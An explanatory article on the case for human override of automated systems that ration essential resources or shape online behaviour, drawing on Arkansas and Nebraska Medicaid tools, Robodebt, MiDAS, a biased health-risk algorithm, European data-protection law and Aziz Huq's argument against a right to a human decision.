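# Human override of AI systems that allocate essential resources or manipulate people

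## What the requirement is and where it comes from

Human override of an automated system is the ability of a person to change, stop or reverse what software does to somebody. Lawmakers, regulators and drafters of AI ethics codes ask for it mostly where software helps decide who receives something scarce and necessary, such as home care, income support or medical treatment, and where software shapes what people see and feel, usually online, in ways that may bypass their judgement. French legislators wrote a version of the requirement into law in 1978. What it would mean in practice varies a good deal, as two American cases show.

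### Two cases

Tammy Dobbs, who lives in Arkansas, relied on home care from Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In 2016 an assessor typed her answers to a long series of questions into a laptop and told her she would get only about four hours of help a day. When Dobbs protested, the assessor answered, "Sorry, that's what the computer is showing me," according to an account in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI. IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* recounts that before Arkansas adopted the software, its assessors had wide leeway to set the hours they thought necessary. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer who sued Arkansas over the new system and won, told Axios for *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that thousands of residents lost hours under it.

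A person was present throughout Dobbs's assessment, but people no longer set the hours. The requirement would mean that someone with authority over her case, either the assessor or a superior, had to be able to consider her circumstances and grant more hours than the program had calculated.

The other case concerns Kaley, a 20-year-old from Chico, California, whom court papers identify as K.G.M. She began watching YouTube at six. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media addiction* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that she joined Instagram at nine, while *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that she was eleven. She testified that as a child she was on social media "all day long", ran to the school bathroom to check her likes, and developed depression and body dysmorphia. Her lawyers blamed the apps'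 design, citing endless feeds, autoplaying videos, constant notifications and beauty filters. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and Google was a substantial factor in her harm, and set damages at $6 million.

Two of the twelve jurors disagreed throughout, and the companies contest the finding. Their lawyers pointed to abuse at home, a therapist who had never recorded social media as a factor, and data showing Kaley averaged about a minute a day on YouTube's short-video feed. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies have appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

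It is much less obvious what human intervention would have meant for Kaley. Automated systems made a long series of small decisions about what to show her next. There was no official refusal or other single decision to reverse, and nobody could sensibly approve each of the small ones by hand. Intervention might mean a control that lets a user or parent switch off autoplay, and the companies' lawyers pointed to such tools. It might mean an employee with the power to withdraw a feature that harms children. Or it might come from outside the companies, as it did here, some fourteen years after she first opened the app.

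### Terms

An *allocation system* is software that decides or ranks who receives a limited good, such as care, money, housing or an organ. Home care in the United States is one such good. *States’ Management of Medicaid Home Care Spending in 2026* (2026), a brief from the health policy research organisation KFF, found that 46 of the 49 states that responded cap enrolment or spending in their home care waivers, the programmes through which states fund much of this care. An *essential resource* is a good that people cannot easily do without or obtain elsewhere, such as health care, income support, housing, food, water or power. Dobbs's care qualifies because the alternative she feared was a nursing home.

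*Manipulation* is influence that bypasses a person's deliberation or exploits a weakness instead of giving reasons. Whether an endless feed manipulates people is debatable. Under this definition, the answer depends on how the feed keeps them on the app, and the hours they spend there are not evidence either way. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, treated continued use as evidence of choice when he asked the jury why people would keep using a product if they were not having a good experience.

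The *deployer* is the organisation that uses a system on people, as distinct from the developer that built it. Arkansas was a deployer, while Meta is both deployer and developer. *Human intervention* is any act by which a person can change, stop or reverse what an automated system does, and it takes several forms. An *override* replaces the system's output in a particular case with a person's decision. *Escalation* passes the case to someone with more authority under stated conditions. An *appeal* is a review that the affected person requests after the decision.

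Staff start an override or an escalation, but an appeal has to come from the person who has just lost something, and that person must first find out that there is a decision to contest. An appeal may also achieve little, as in Nebraska, which uses an assessment called interRAI to place disabled people in funding tiers. Lehn Straub appealed the tier it produced for his son Doug, and 237 other families also appealed. The state health department both made the determinations and ruled on the appeals, and it had granted none when Flatwater Free Press published *Benefits slashed*.

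In August 2026 the department hired a consultant to review the tool, according to *Nebraska HHS hires consultant to review disability assessment tool* (Dunker, 2026). That makes it harder to believe that there were no reversals because every tier was right. *Families say Nebraska's new tool to assess disabilities doesn't match loved ones'* (Reyes, 2026) reports that families still complained that the results did not match their relatives' lives. Advocates wanted the governor to suspend the funding cuts until the review was over, according to *Advocates of Nebraska’s ‘most vulnerable’ call on Pillen to pause funding cuts* (Gonzalez, 2026). Such a pause is also human intervention, but it differs from an override or an appeal because it holds back the system's effects for everybody at once.

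### Where the person stands

A human can occupy three positions around an automated system.

- **Approving each decision.** The software recommends, and nothing takes effect until a person agrees. People in the field usually call this having a human "in the loop".
- **Monitoring and stepping in.** The system acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt it.
- **Reviewing afterwards.** The decision has already taken effect when a person looks at it, because someone appealed or because an auditor drew the case.

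Human approval of each decision is only as effective as the attention the approver gives it, even though it looks like the strongest safeguard. It is at least feasible for a benefit award or a refused operation, but an assessor who just reads out a number from a screen gives formal approval without contributing anything to the decision.

Monitoring suits systems that act too often or too fast for individual approval, but the people monitoring may fail to intervene in time. In *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, Conn (2017) asked several researchers about human control. John Havens, who then directed an AI ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, said the most dangerous arrangement is one in which people are told to sit there because the system works 99% of the time. He was referring to research on self-driving cars and similar systems, in which people stopped paying attention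 when problems were rare and then struggled to take over when one occurred. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, added that humans are too slow to intervene in time in areas such as algorithmic trading.

Reviewing a decision afterwards avoids both difficulties, since the reviewer can take as long as the case needs, but the harm may already have happened. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, by the legal team behind the Arkansas litigation, reports that when the state later found people ineligible, many lost their care immediately, before they could appeal. A successful appeal can restore the entitlement, but it can't make up for the care people missed in the meantime, such as help getting out of bed.

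### Fixed rules, learned models and language models

Some of this software applies rules that people wrote in advance, such as a set number of points for being unable to dress without help. Machine-learning systems instead calculate from past cases how much weight to give each factor. Language models, which learn to produce text by training on large amounts of it, can read an applicant's letter and draft a recommendation.

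Public bodies are giving AI a larger role in allocating essential resources. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, has a new scheme that uses AI to evaluate requests for prior authorisation, meaning permission before a treatment goes ahead. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group critical of the scheme, sued for information about it and obtained roughly 1,000 pages of records. According to the group's reading in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), the records show widespread delays and denials of care, as well as reports of patient harm. States are also handing part of the work of checking eligibility to AI. Axios noted that a slight mismatch in the income a person reports on different applications can be enough to remove someone who qualifies.

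The case for human intervention applies to simple software as well as complex software. After its court defeat, Arkansas replaced its program with a simpler one. According to the litigants, the old system had cut people's hours, while the new one found 30% of those on the programme entitled to no care at all. Whether a points table or a neural network takes away someone's care, the decision may be wrong, and that person depends on someone being able to correct it. The technique does affect what a reviewer can check, and therefore how intervention should be organised. Anyone can read a written rule, while even specialists may struggle to explain why a learned model produced a given answer.

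### From the French law of 1978 to the 1995 Directive

Legislators took much the same view from the start, and wrote rules for automated processing in general. Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, traces the idea to a French scandal over a government database called SAFARI. A news report had revealed a plan to link all the state's data on its citizens through a single identifier. Under the government's 1976 draft bill, no court or administrative decision assessing human behaviour could have automated processing as its sole basis. Parliament extended the ban to private decisions. For courts, it also removed the word "sole", so that judges could not base a decision even partly on an automated personality profile.

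The parliamentary report behind the law raised concerns that are still current. It noted "crime coefficients" in the United States and warned that decisions would lose their humane character and that officials would shirk responsibility when faced with a computer. It also conceded that human decisions were fallible. Kayser-Bril (2019), in *Automating Society 2019*, calls the French ban unconditional, but it covered only decisions that assess human behaviour. Kayser-Bril also notes that the police seem to have felt only loosely bound by the law, since a parliamentary review in 2011 found that over a quarter of their databases had lacked legal authorisation. That finding concerns a different part of the same act, but it suggests that passing the act was not enough to ensure compliance.

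Hardly any other country copied the rule until 1990, when the European Commission proposed one for the whole Community. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) gives the Commission's two reasons. The first is that people lose any chance to influence a decision if an institution bases it on their "data shadow" alone. The second is that a computer's output has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so an official may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. Psychologists call the second problem *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should have led to a different answer.

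The two reasons support somewhat different remedies. A hearing addresses the worry about exclusion, but adding an official does much less to reduce automation bias, because the official is prone to it.

Article 15 of the European Community's 1995 Data Protection Directive gave every person the right not to be subject to decisions that had legal or other significant effects and were based solely on automated processing. The right applied when the processing was meant to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. The article allowed exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law, provided there were safeguards such as a chance for the person to put their point of view.

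The article's scope depended heavily on the word "solely". Bygrave observed that on the strictest reading the article would have covered nothing, since people write every program. He proposed that a decision is solely automated if no person actively assesses the result before it becomes final, even when the paperwork names someone as the decision-maker. European law did not apply in Arkansas, but Dobbs's allotment would have counted as solely automated by this test, despite the assessor's involvement. Bygrave also pointed out that the remedy was modest, since an organisation facing an objection had to review its criteria critically but did not have to change them. The Commission's 2012 proposal for a successor law included an explicit right "to obtain human intervention", which is now in force under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation.

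### The AI principles of 2017 to 2019

The idea then spread from data protection to the ethics codes that AI researchers and governments began to write. In January 2017 a conference in California produced the 23 principles listed in Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Asilomar AI Principles*. Under the human control principle, humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist, told Conn that he liked the spirit of this principle but found it unclear what would violate it, because people have in some sense delegated every decision an AI system makes.

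Greene's doubt points to a change from 1995. Article 15 gave a right to the person affected by the decision, whereas the Asilomar principle gives the choice to "humans", which in practice tends to mean the deployer. The Arkansas officials who adopted the care algorithm chose to delegate, so they arguably complied with the principle even though Dobbs had no recourse.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, followed with its own principles in 2019. They call for safeguards "such as capacity for human determination", which the OECD commentary explains as a human in the loop. The safeguards need only be appropriate to the context, which leaves considerable discretion to whoever judges the context. In the same year, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published ethics guidelines that list human agency and oversight first among seven requirements. That requirement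 covers both people's control over AI systems and systems that steer behaviour in ways users find hard to detect.

A non-binding code from Smart Dubai, a government body in the emirate, also covers both concerns. Under the code, designated people should be able to override or reverse systems that significantly affect lives, users should have a built-in way to appeal, and AI should not "deceive and manipulate".

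### Why allocation and manipulation appear together

Rationing home care and arranging a video feed both affect people who cannot easily leave and cannot easily see what is being done to them. Dobbs could not have refused the state's care without risking an institution, and De Liban had to investigate to establish that an algorithm was behind the cuts. Kaley was a child who could see the posts but not the reasoning behind the design. Her lawyers showed the jury an internal memo recording that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps. Customers who dislike a service normally go elsewhere or complain, but when they can do neither, someone better placed has to correct the problem.

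Lawyers saw early that allocation and manipulation can overlap. Bygrave argued in 2000 that a "decision" under Article 15 could include an action to influence a person, with or without that person's knowledge, and gave the example of banner advertisements that adjust to a visitor's browsing history. Most advertising seemed too trivial to count. But a website that quietly quotes one visitor a higher price than another, or withholds an offer, is both allocating something and exploiting the visitor's ignorance. Bygrave returned to the subject in *Machine Learning, Cognitive Sovereignty and Data Protection Rights*, which opens with the scholar Shoshana Zuboff's warning that behaviour modification escapes our awareness and so "can neither be mourned nor resisted".

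Allocation systems and feeds are similar only in some ways. An allocation leaves a dated decision about a named person, which an official can reopen, but years of scrolling leave no such record. A right that legislators framed around decisions therefore fits a feed rather badly.

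## How automated allocation works and where errors enter

In most allocation systems, an agency collects facts about a person, software turns them into a score or a class and compares it with a threshold or with other people's scores, and the agency fits the result to a fixed budget. Errors can enter at every step, and later steps rarely remove them because each works only with what the previous one produced. Medicaid home care is a useful example because researchers have obtained the scoring rules that several US states use.

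### Gathering the facts

*Calculated Need* (Osman, Paul and Weil, 2025), a study for the advocacy group Upturn, compares the home care rules of Mississippi, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey and Washington, DC. All five start from a home care questionnaire of more than 250 questions by interRAI, the organisation behind the assessment that Nebraska families appealed against. An assessor visits the applicant and rates how much help they need with tasks such as dressing and eating, from 0 (complete independence) to 6 (complete dependence).

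The rating for these daily activities covers only the three days before the visit. Someone whose pain flares up every few weeks may have three good days and be rated as needing no help. People also forget falls, overestimate what they can do, or feel too embarrassed to answer honestly.

Washington, DC used a seven-day window until it adopted the interRAI questionnaire, which uses three days. Legal advocates objected that three days were too few. The city's Medicaid agency answered that people remember a shorter period more accurately, and that anyone whose few days had been unusual could ask for a new date or a reassessment. Faulty memory does cause errors, but the agency's answer assumes that applicants know about the window and understand how it affects their score.

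InterRAI points to research on the questionnaire's reliability. Some of it measured how closely two assessors agreed about the same person. That measure cannot reveal this problem, because both assessors would record the same three good days.

### From answers to a score

The software then uses only some of the answers. Some states add up points, while others check whether the applicant fits one of a few set profiles, such as needing help with three daily activities and having a cognitive limitation. Osman and colleagues ran one real person's anonymised answers through all five sets of rules. The person had survived a stroke and had heart failure, diabetes, incontinence, severe pain and trouble balancing. They needed a lot of help with housework and shopping, but only limited help with dressing and washing.

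| Jurisdiction | interRAI questions counted | Method | Result for the same person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebraska | 72 | Four profiles | Eligible |
| Mississippi | 48, plus 23 of its own | Points, threshold 50 | Eligible with 87.5 |
| New Jersey | 11, plus one of its own | Three profiles | Ineligible |
| Missouri | 57 | Points, threshold 18 | Ineligible with 9 |
| Washington, DC | 31 | Points, threshold 9 | Ineligible with 7 |

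The person lived in Missouri, had received home care there for years, and lost it when the state changed its formula.

Osman and colleagues conclude that these tools are budgetary instruments and do not measure need objectively, but the comparison alone does not quite establish that. Federal rules reserve this care for people who would otherwise need an institution but let each state define who qualifies, so some of the disagreement is ordinary policy difference. Cases where software departs from a state's own regulations are better evidence of error. Missouri applies the same regulations to nursing homes and home care, and they award points for the therapy a person needs and receives. The home care software counts only sessions from the previous seven days, so an applicant who missed a week may get no points where a nursing home assessor would give three.

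Recent sessions are a *proxy* here, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. Almost every score uses proxies because need is hard to measure directly. A proxy does the most damage when it is less accurate for some people than for others and the person completing the form cannot correct the result, as in Australia's aged-care assessments.

### The threshold and the budget

In 2017 Missouri's legislature raised the score required for home care from 21 points to 24 as part of an effort to reduce spending. It also lowered the cap on the cost of each person's care, which cut help for those with the highest needs from six hours a day to four.

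The state's health department worried that the new threshold was excluding people who should qualify, and had consultants design a new formula. It published the draft in 2018, which is unusual. Upturn and a legal aid organisation tested the draft on a sample of assessments and found the formula would disqualify as many as 66% of the people then eligible. Another consultant put the figure at 19% for a later version, and the department estimated 8 to 9% for the version it fully introduced in October 2024.

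Osman and colleagues argue that the changing percentages show the task was never objective, since an objective measure would have excluded a similar share each time. This goes a little too far, because designers of any measuring instrument revise bad early drafts. But the department does not seem to have had an independent measure of need to check the drafts against, and it appears to have used an acceptable number of refusals instead. In Nebraska, consultants told officials that some states adjust their criteria to suit their budgets, and that Nebraska could choose whether to "tighten it up". One official replied that wrongly excluding someone was the greater worry, and the state kept its broad criteria.

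A state with a limited budget cannot fund care for everyone, so setting a threshold by money is not a mistake in itself. But the agency misleads a refused applicant if it tells her that she does not need care when it has actually decided not to pay for people at her level of need. She will then contest the facts of her assessment, and an assessor who rechecks them may find nothing to correct.

Where the number of places is fixed, ranking people makes more sense than a threshold. Ferzana (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, writes the task as an optimisation problem. For a single good with C places, it comes down to this:

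maximise Σ πᵢ · E[uᵢ], subject to Σ πᵢ ≤ C

Here πᵢ is 1 if person i gets a place and 0 otherwise, and E[uᵢ] is the benefit that person can expect from it. The software can only estimate that benefit. Benefit also differs from risk, since a patient in moderate danger may gain much more from a monitored bed than one in great danger.

Ferzana simulated 500 patients competing for 50 scanning slots and 30 monitored beds. Ranking them by estimated benefit produced 18 to 25% more total benefit than serving everyone above a risk threshold until capacity ran out, although both methods used equally accurate predictions. This illustrates how a good prediction can still lead to a poor allocation. The size of the gain is weak evidence about real hospitals, because the patients were simulated and Ferzana scored both methods on the quantity that the ranking method was designed to maximise.

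### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 200 places in a home care programme, and we know which 200 need it most. The tool gives 150 of the places to people in that group. The other 50 places go to applicants who need care less, so 50 of the neediest people go without. The two numbers must match because there are as many places as people in the neediest group.

The tool sorted 900 of the 1,000 applicants correctly, accepting 150 and refusing 750, so its vendor could truthfully advertise 90% accuracy. That figure is not very informative, because refusing everyone would be 80% accurate. The tool accepted 150 of the 200 neediest applicants, or 75%. A lottery for the same number of places would have reached only about 40 of them, so the tool is much better than chance.

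A budget shortage causes the same kind of harm even when the tool makes no errors. If the programme had only 150 places, a perfect tool would still leave 50 of the neediest people without care. In the original example, 50 of the 800 refusals (one in 16) are wrong, and while the budget stays fixed, correcting any of them means taking a place from somebody else.

It also matters who the 50 are. Suppose 60 of the neediest people have conditions that come and go, and 45 of the 50 misses fall on them because the three-day window hides this. Only 25% of these 60 get a place, compared with 96% of the other 140. The overall success rate is still 75%, so nobody could detect the disparity from that figure alone.

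A flaw in a formula affects everyone whose circumstances the formula gets wrong, while a harsh human assessor affects only the people she visits. Arkansas's formula reduced care hours for nearly half of the people on the programme, according to *Automation and the Fight for Healthcare* (Osman, Paul and Weil, 2025). The same article points out that winning an appeal does not change the algorithm, so the next person with the same problem has to appeal as well.

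### The health-risk algorithm: cost in place of need

Large US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and attention from nurses. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to identify the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

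The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, and the hospital used that prediction as a measure of need. The choice was defensible because sicker people do cost more on average, the programme was partly meant to save money, and most of the industry did the same. The software also predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995.

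But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably because they had more difficulty getting care and less trust in the health system, and because some doctors treated them differently. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The formula did not include race, and anyone who checked only its cost predictions would have found very little wrong.

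Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect of removing this gap. They repeatedly replaced a healthier White patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the two were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is an ideal, because the simulation used information about patients' actual health that no prediction could fully match. The researchers also trained new models on the same data, which give a better idea of what a replacement could achieve. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions.

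Doctors reviewed the scores before the enrollment decision and could see information from the patients' records, but they changed the outcome very little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that drew patients at random from those with similar scores, and the difference was not statistically significant. If the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores had been chosen, 26.9% would have been Black. Some of the gap may come from administrative rules that the simulation left out, but the doctors do not seem to have been an effective safeguard.

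Changing the proxy reduced the bias much more. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. They planned to include the change in a future release.

### Robodebt: a yearly income in place of a fortnightly one

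Robodebt, an Australian government scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits, began with pilots in 2015. By law, a recipient's benefit depended on what they had earned in each fortnight, but the tax office held only the total that an employer had reported for a longer period, often a whole year. According to the royal commission's account, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), software compared the employer's figure with what the recipient had declared and asked the recipient to explain any difference online. If the recipient gave no acceptable explanation, the software divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights and recorded a debt wherever the average was above the permitted income.

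Someone might earn A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the second half. That income averages A$500 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, so the software would show A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights for which the person had truthfully declared none. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the royal commission, explained in Austaxpolicy that the method was especially unsuitable for students, because the tax year and academic year do not coincide.

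The government had compared these records for years before Robodebt, but treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Each year, officers picked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files, checked them, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Robodebt covered 866,857 mismatches from three financial years. Its designers wanted as little staff involvement as possible because the savings depended on it. They left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

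In the pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, and many letters went to old addresses, so the department could have expected to calculate most debts from averages. Those who did respond had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months.

The lack of human checks was only part of the problem. During 2015 the department ran a manual version, in which officers handled the cases but still raised debts from the tax figures when people did not reply. Officers who apply an unsound rule will produce the same wrong debts, only more slowly. In-house lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and the proposal that went to cabinet did not mention averaging. The government expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, most of it from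 this scheme.

The government continued the scheme despite heavy public criticism until November 2019, when it stopped raising debts from averaged income alone. A court found the scheme unlawful at about the same time. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced all debts that relied on averaging to zero, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. *Accountability and justice*, which called for the royal commission, puts the illegitimate debts at A$1.73 billion against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The later government that set up the commission put the number of victims at more than 500,000 in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

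### MiDAS: automatic findings of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to decide fraud cases in October 2013. Wage and payment records can't establish fraud by themselves, because fraud depends on what the claimant knew and intended, and an overpayment may be an honest mistake by the claimant or the agency. MiDAS issued fraud findings without anyone checking them and automatically added penalties, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024). The penalty was four times the disputed benefits, so someone accused of fraudulently collecting $10,000 could owe $50,000 before interest. The system also reopened old claims, some from 2007.

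InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that the state acknowledged that 93% of the findings no human had reviewed were wrong. By then, the state had confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 findings made up to August 2015 were false, and it was still checking others. This share is lower, presumably because the larger group included cases that staff had handled and cases the state had not yet re-examined. The difference doesn't show how many errors human review would have prevented, since the reviewed cases may have been different to begin with. But with a 93% error rate, checking even a fairly small sample by hand would have alerted the agency within weeks.

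Michigan took money from people's pay and tax refunds to collect the supposed debts. The Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) describes these seizures as wrongful and without due process. Claimants sued in 2015, and a judge approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that about 3,000 people were to share it and would get back more than the agency had wrongly collected from them. The agency had estimated early on that more than 40,000 people were affected, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). One claimant objected to the settlement at the final hearing because her claim for a share had failed.

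## Why keep a human, and for which decisions

MiDAS is an easy case for human intervention because almost any check would have improved on its unreviewed findings of fraud. It is harder to say whether people should have a right to a human decision when the software works reasonably well. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that in general they should not. He examines the main justifications for such a right where the state hands out benefits or burdens, and finds each too weak to support it.

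For Huq, the version of the right worth debating is a right to have a person judge the case after the software has classified it. Like Bygrave, he sets aside the human work of building the software. He also limits the debate to decisions that agencies make in large numbers and can predict from past data, which include welfare eligibility and bail but not most trials.

### Cases that the rules did not foresee

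Whoever writes a rule has to decide in advance which facts matter, and some applicants will have a relevant fact that nobody thought of. Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that automated decisions often rely too heavily on quantifiable data, which changes the nature of the decision. Records can also be wrong. Huq recounts the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who did not get federal housing assistance because she failed an automated background check. Nobody discovered the mistake until one person took the trouble to look into the result.

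Huq answers that if the law fixes a closed list of relevant facts, as many benefit rules do, a new fact makes no difference, however sympathetic the reviewer. If the software ignores something that should count, Huq thinks the agency should add it to the data, which would help everyone in the same position. Human discretion also introduces errors. In 2005 the US Supreme Court freed federal judges from mandatory sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a very simple algorithm. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions, and some studies found wider racial disparities too.

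The point about closed lists does not settle Taylor's case, because even a closed rule gives the wrong result when the record is wrong. The point about discretion is more serious, because a reviewer can also reverse correct decisions. The imaginary home care tool refused 800 people, 50 of them wrongly. Suppose a reviewer checks all 800 and the programme can pay for extra places. If the reviewer catches 60% of the mistakes, that corrects 30 cases. Review then reduces total errors only if the reviewer wrongly reverses fewer than 30 of the 750 correct refusals, or 4%. This limit falls as the software makes fewer wrong refusals.

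That calculation treats both kinds of error as equally bad. More generally, review does more good than harm if:

w × d × 50 > f × 750

Here d is the share of wrongful refusals that the reviewer catches, f is the share of correct refusals that the reviewer wrongly reverses, and w is the number of wrongful awards that would be as bad as one wrongful refusal. With w at 5, the same reviewer could wrongly reverse almost 20% of the correct refusals and still do more good than harm. Much of the disagreement is about w. Losing home care can put someone in an institution, while a wrongful award mainly costs money, which suggests that w is high. Huq replies that the money could have gone to somebody needier, and when the budget is fixed, that brings w closer to 1.

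### Reasons from someone who can change the outcome

A person who loses something important arguably deserves an explanation from someone who can act on her response. Dobbs's assessor could tell her only what the computer showed. Huq cites research suggesting that people are more likely to obey the law after an official gives them a chance to be heard, though he notes that other researchers dispute the evidence.

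Huq doubts, however, that meeting an official is always the more dignified option. In a busy welfare office, a stranger with power over the applicant may go through her failings in a hurry and perhaps take a dislike to her, which she avoids if software makes the decision. He also argues that automated decisions have reasons, which people settled when they designed the system, and that another program may explain a complex model better than an official could.

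This is a good answer to anyone who thinks having a human present is enough. It is less helpful in Dobbs's case, because she already had a human in front of her but no one with the authority to grant more hours. An accurate explanation would have told her why she was losing care but given her no way to get it back.

Huq makes a narrower concession, using an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, can guess blue and usually be right, but a friend who walks past can see the colour. Statistical evidence resembles the owner's guess. It may be good enough for a prediction, but it is a poor basis for punishing someone for a past act, because a penalty that does not depend on what the person did will not deter anyone. Huq thinks the point has limited reach because most public uses of machine learning are predictions.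 It does apply to MiDAS, which accused particular people of fraud. Accusations therefore need individual evidence more than forecasts do, but having an official decide does not guarantee that such evidence is used, and a program can use it too.

### Responsibility and errors at scale

Someone should have to answer for harm, and the French legislators of the 1970s feared that officials would blame the computer. The applicant, and later a court, can question a named official. But requiring a signature on every decision may shift the blame to junior employees who had no say in the rule, such as the officers who applied Robodebt's averaging by hand. The people who adopt a rule can answer for it without seeing individual files, as long as the agency records who they are.

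A stronger reason for human checks is that faulty software can harm many people at once. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *The Use of AI by Government Healthcare Agencies* (2026), the health law professor Diane Hoffmann recalls that when US states rechecked who qualified for Medicaid in 2023, programming errors, flawed data and poor oversight caused hundreds of thousands of people to lose coverage wrongly. The states used older, rule-based software. A complaint to the Federal Trade Commission alleged that defective software from the consultancy Deloitte had wrongly ended people's coverage in Texas, and 20 other states used the same software.

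Human involvement also limits how much an agency can do. Huq compares it to friction, since a human step makes each use of state power more expensive. Under Robodebt, which lacked that step, the agency could pursue far more people than officers had before. The value of friction depends on what it slows, though. Requiring an official to approve every case would also delay the first payment to people who qualify, including some who can't wait.

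Scale also makes repairs easier. The maker of the biased health-risk software could greatly reduce the bias in a test version by changing the proxy, but nobody can change the habits of thousands of doctors that way. Huq thinks an agency's limited staff time is usually better spent testing the whole system than reopening single cases. He accepts that individual reviews may help reveal a systemic fault. This matters more than he allows, because an agency that never reviews individual cases relies entirely on its auditors to think of the right problem to look for.

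### Choices about values

Rationing always involves a judgement about whose claim comes first. Software can estimate how much each of two patients would gain from a hospital bed, but it can't settle whether the patient who has waited longer should come before the one who would gain more. Huq agrees that machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component, and for any task where no measurable quantity captures what matters. By that standard, fewer rationing decisions should be automated than his main conclusion suggests. Missouri seems to have had no independent measure of who needed home care, so its formula also looks doubtful by Huq's standard.

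The argument from values requires people to set the priorities, but it leaves open who should apply them and doesn't show that an official should weigh these values afresh in every case. An agency can debate its priorities in public, write them down and apply them to everybody, whereas officials who decide case by case apply values that nobody has discussed. Officials may also favour their own group. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026), a paper on software for distributing humanitarian aid, cites a meta-analysis in which people favoured members of their own group by about a third of a standard deviation.

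### A right to a well-calibrated machine decision

Huq tentatively proposes a different right, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the software must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's common standards of performance. He leaves the requirements of due process, privacy and equality to later work. Because every system makes some mistakes, Taylor's main question under this right would be whether the system that classified her was flawed. Criminal courts accept a similar risk of error, because proof beyond reasonable doubt still allows some wrongful convictions. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* sums up the proposal as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

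The proposal to test the whole system would help people who never complain, and it would avoid a problem with appeals. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* gives the example of pupils who receive low grades that they deserve. If mainly wealthy parents appeal, and fallible reviewers raise their children's marks, the grading becomes less accurate and favours the rich.

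But industry standards are a weak benchmark. The health-risk software might well have met them, since most of the industry used the same proxy. The right also does little for a person with a grievance about their own case. Taylor needed somebody to look at her record, and learning that the background check was right about most other people would hardly have comforted her. An agency can test its software and also review individual cases where the stakes are high.

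### What people say they prefer

Public opinion is less hostile to software than the debate might suggest. In *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?*, Rolison, Gooding and colleagues asked people in Britain about imaginary centres that drew up waiting lists for non-emergency treatment such as physiotherapy. In one study, half of the 300 participants judged centres run by staff and the other half centres run by a computer program. Each centre had between one and five stars for each of four qualities: flexible and communicative decisions, compassion, freedom from bias and freedom from error.

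Participants rated how appropriate it was for each centre to decide, on a scale from 1 to 5. Staff averaged 2.89 and programs 2.58. But a program with four stars for accuracy and three for everything else would score an estimated 3.00, just above the 2.90 for staff with three stars throughout. Compassion had the least effect, and even five stars for it did not close the gap between programs and staff.

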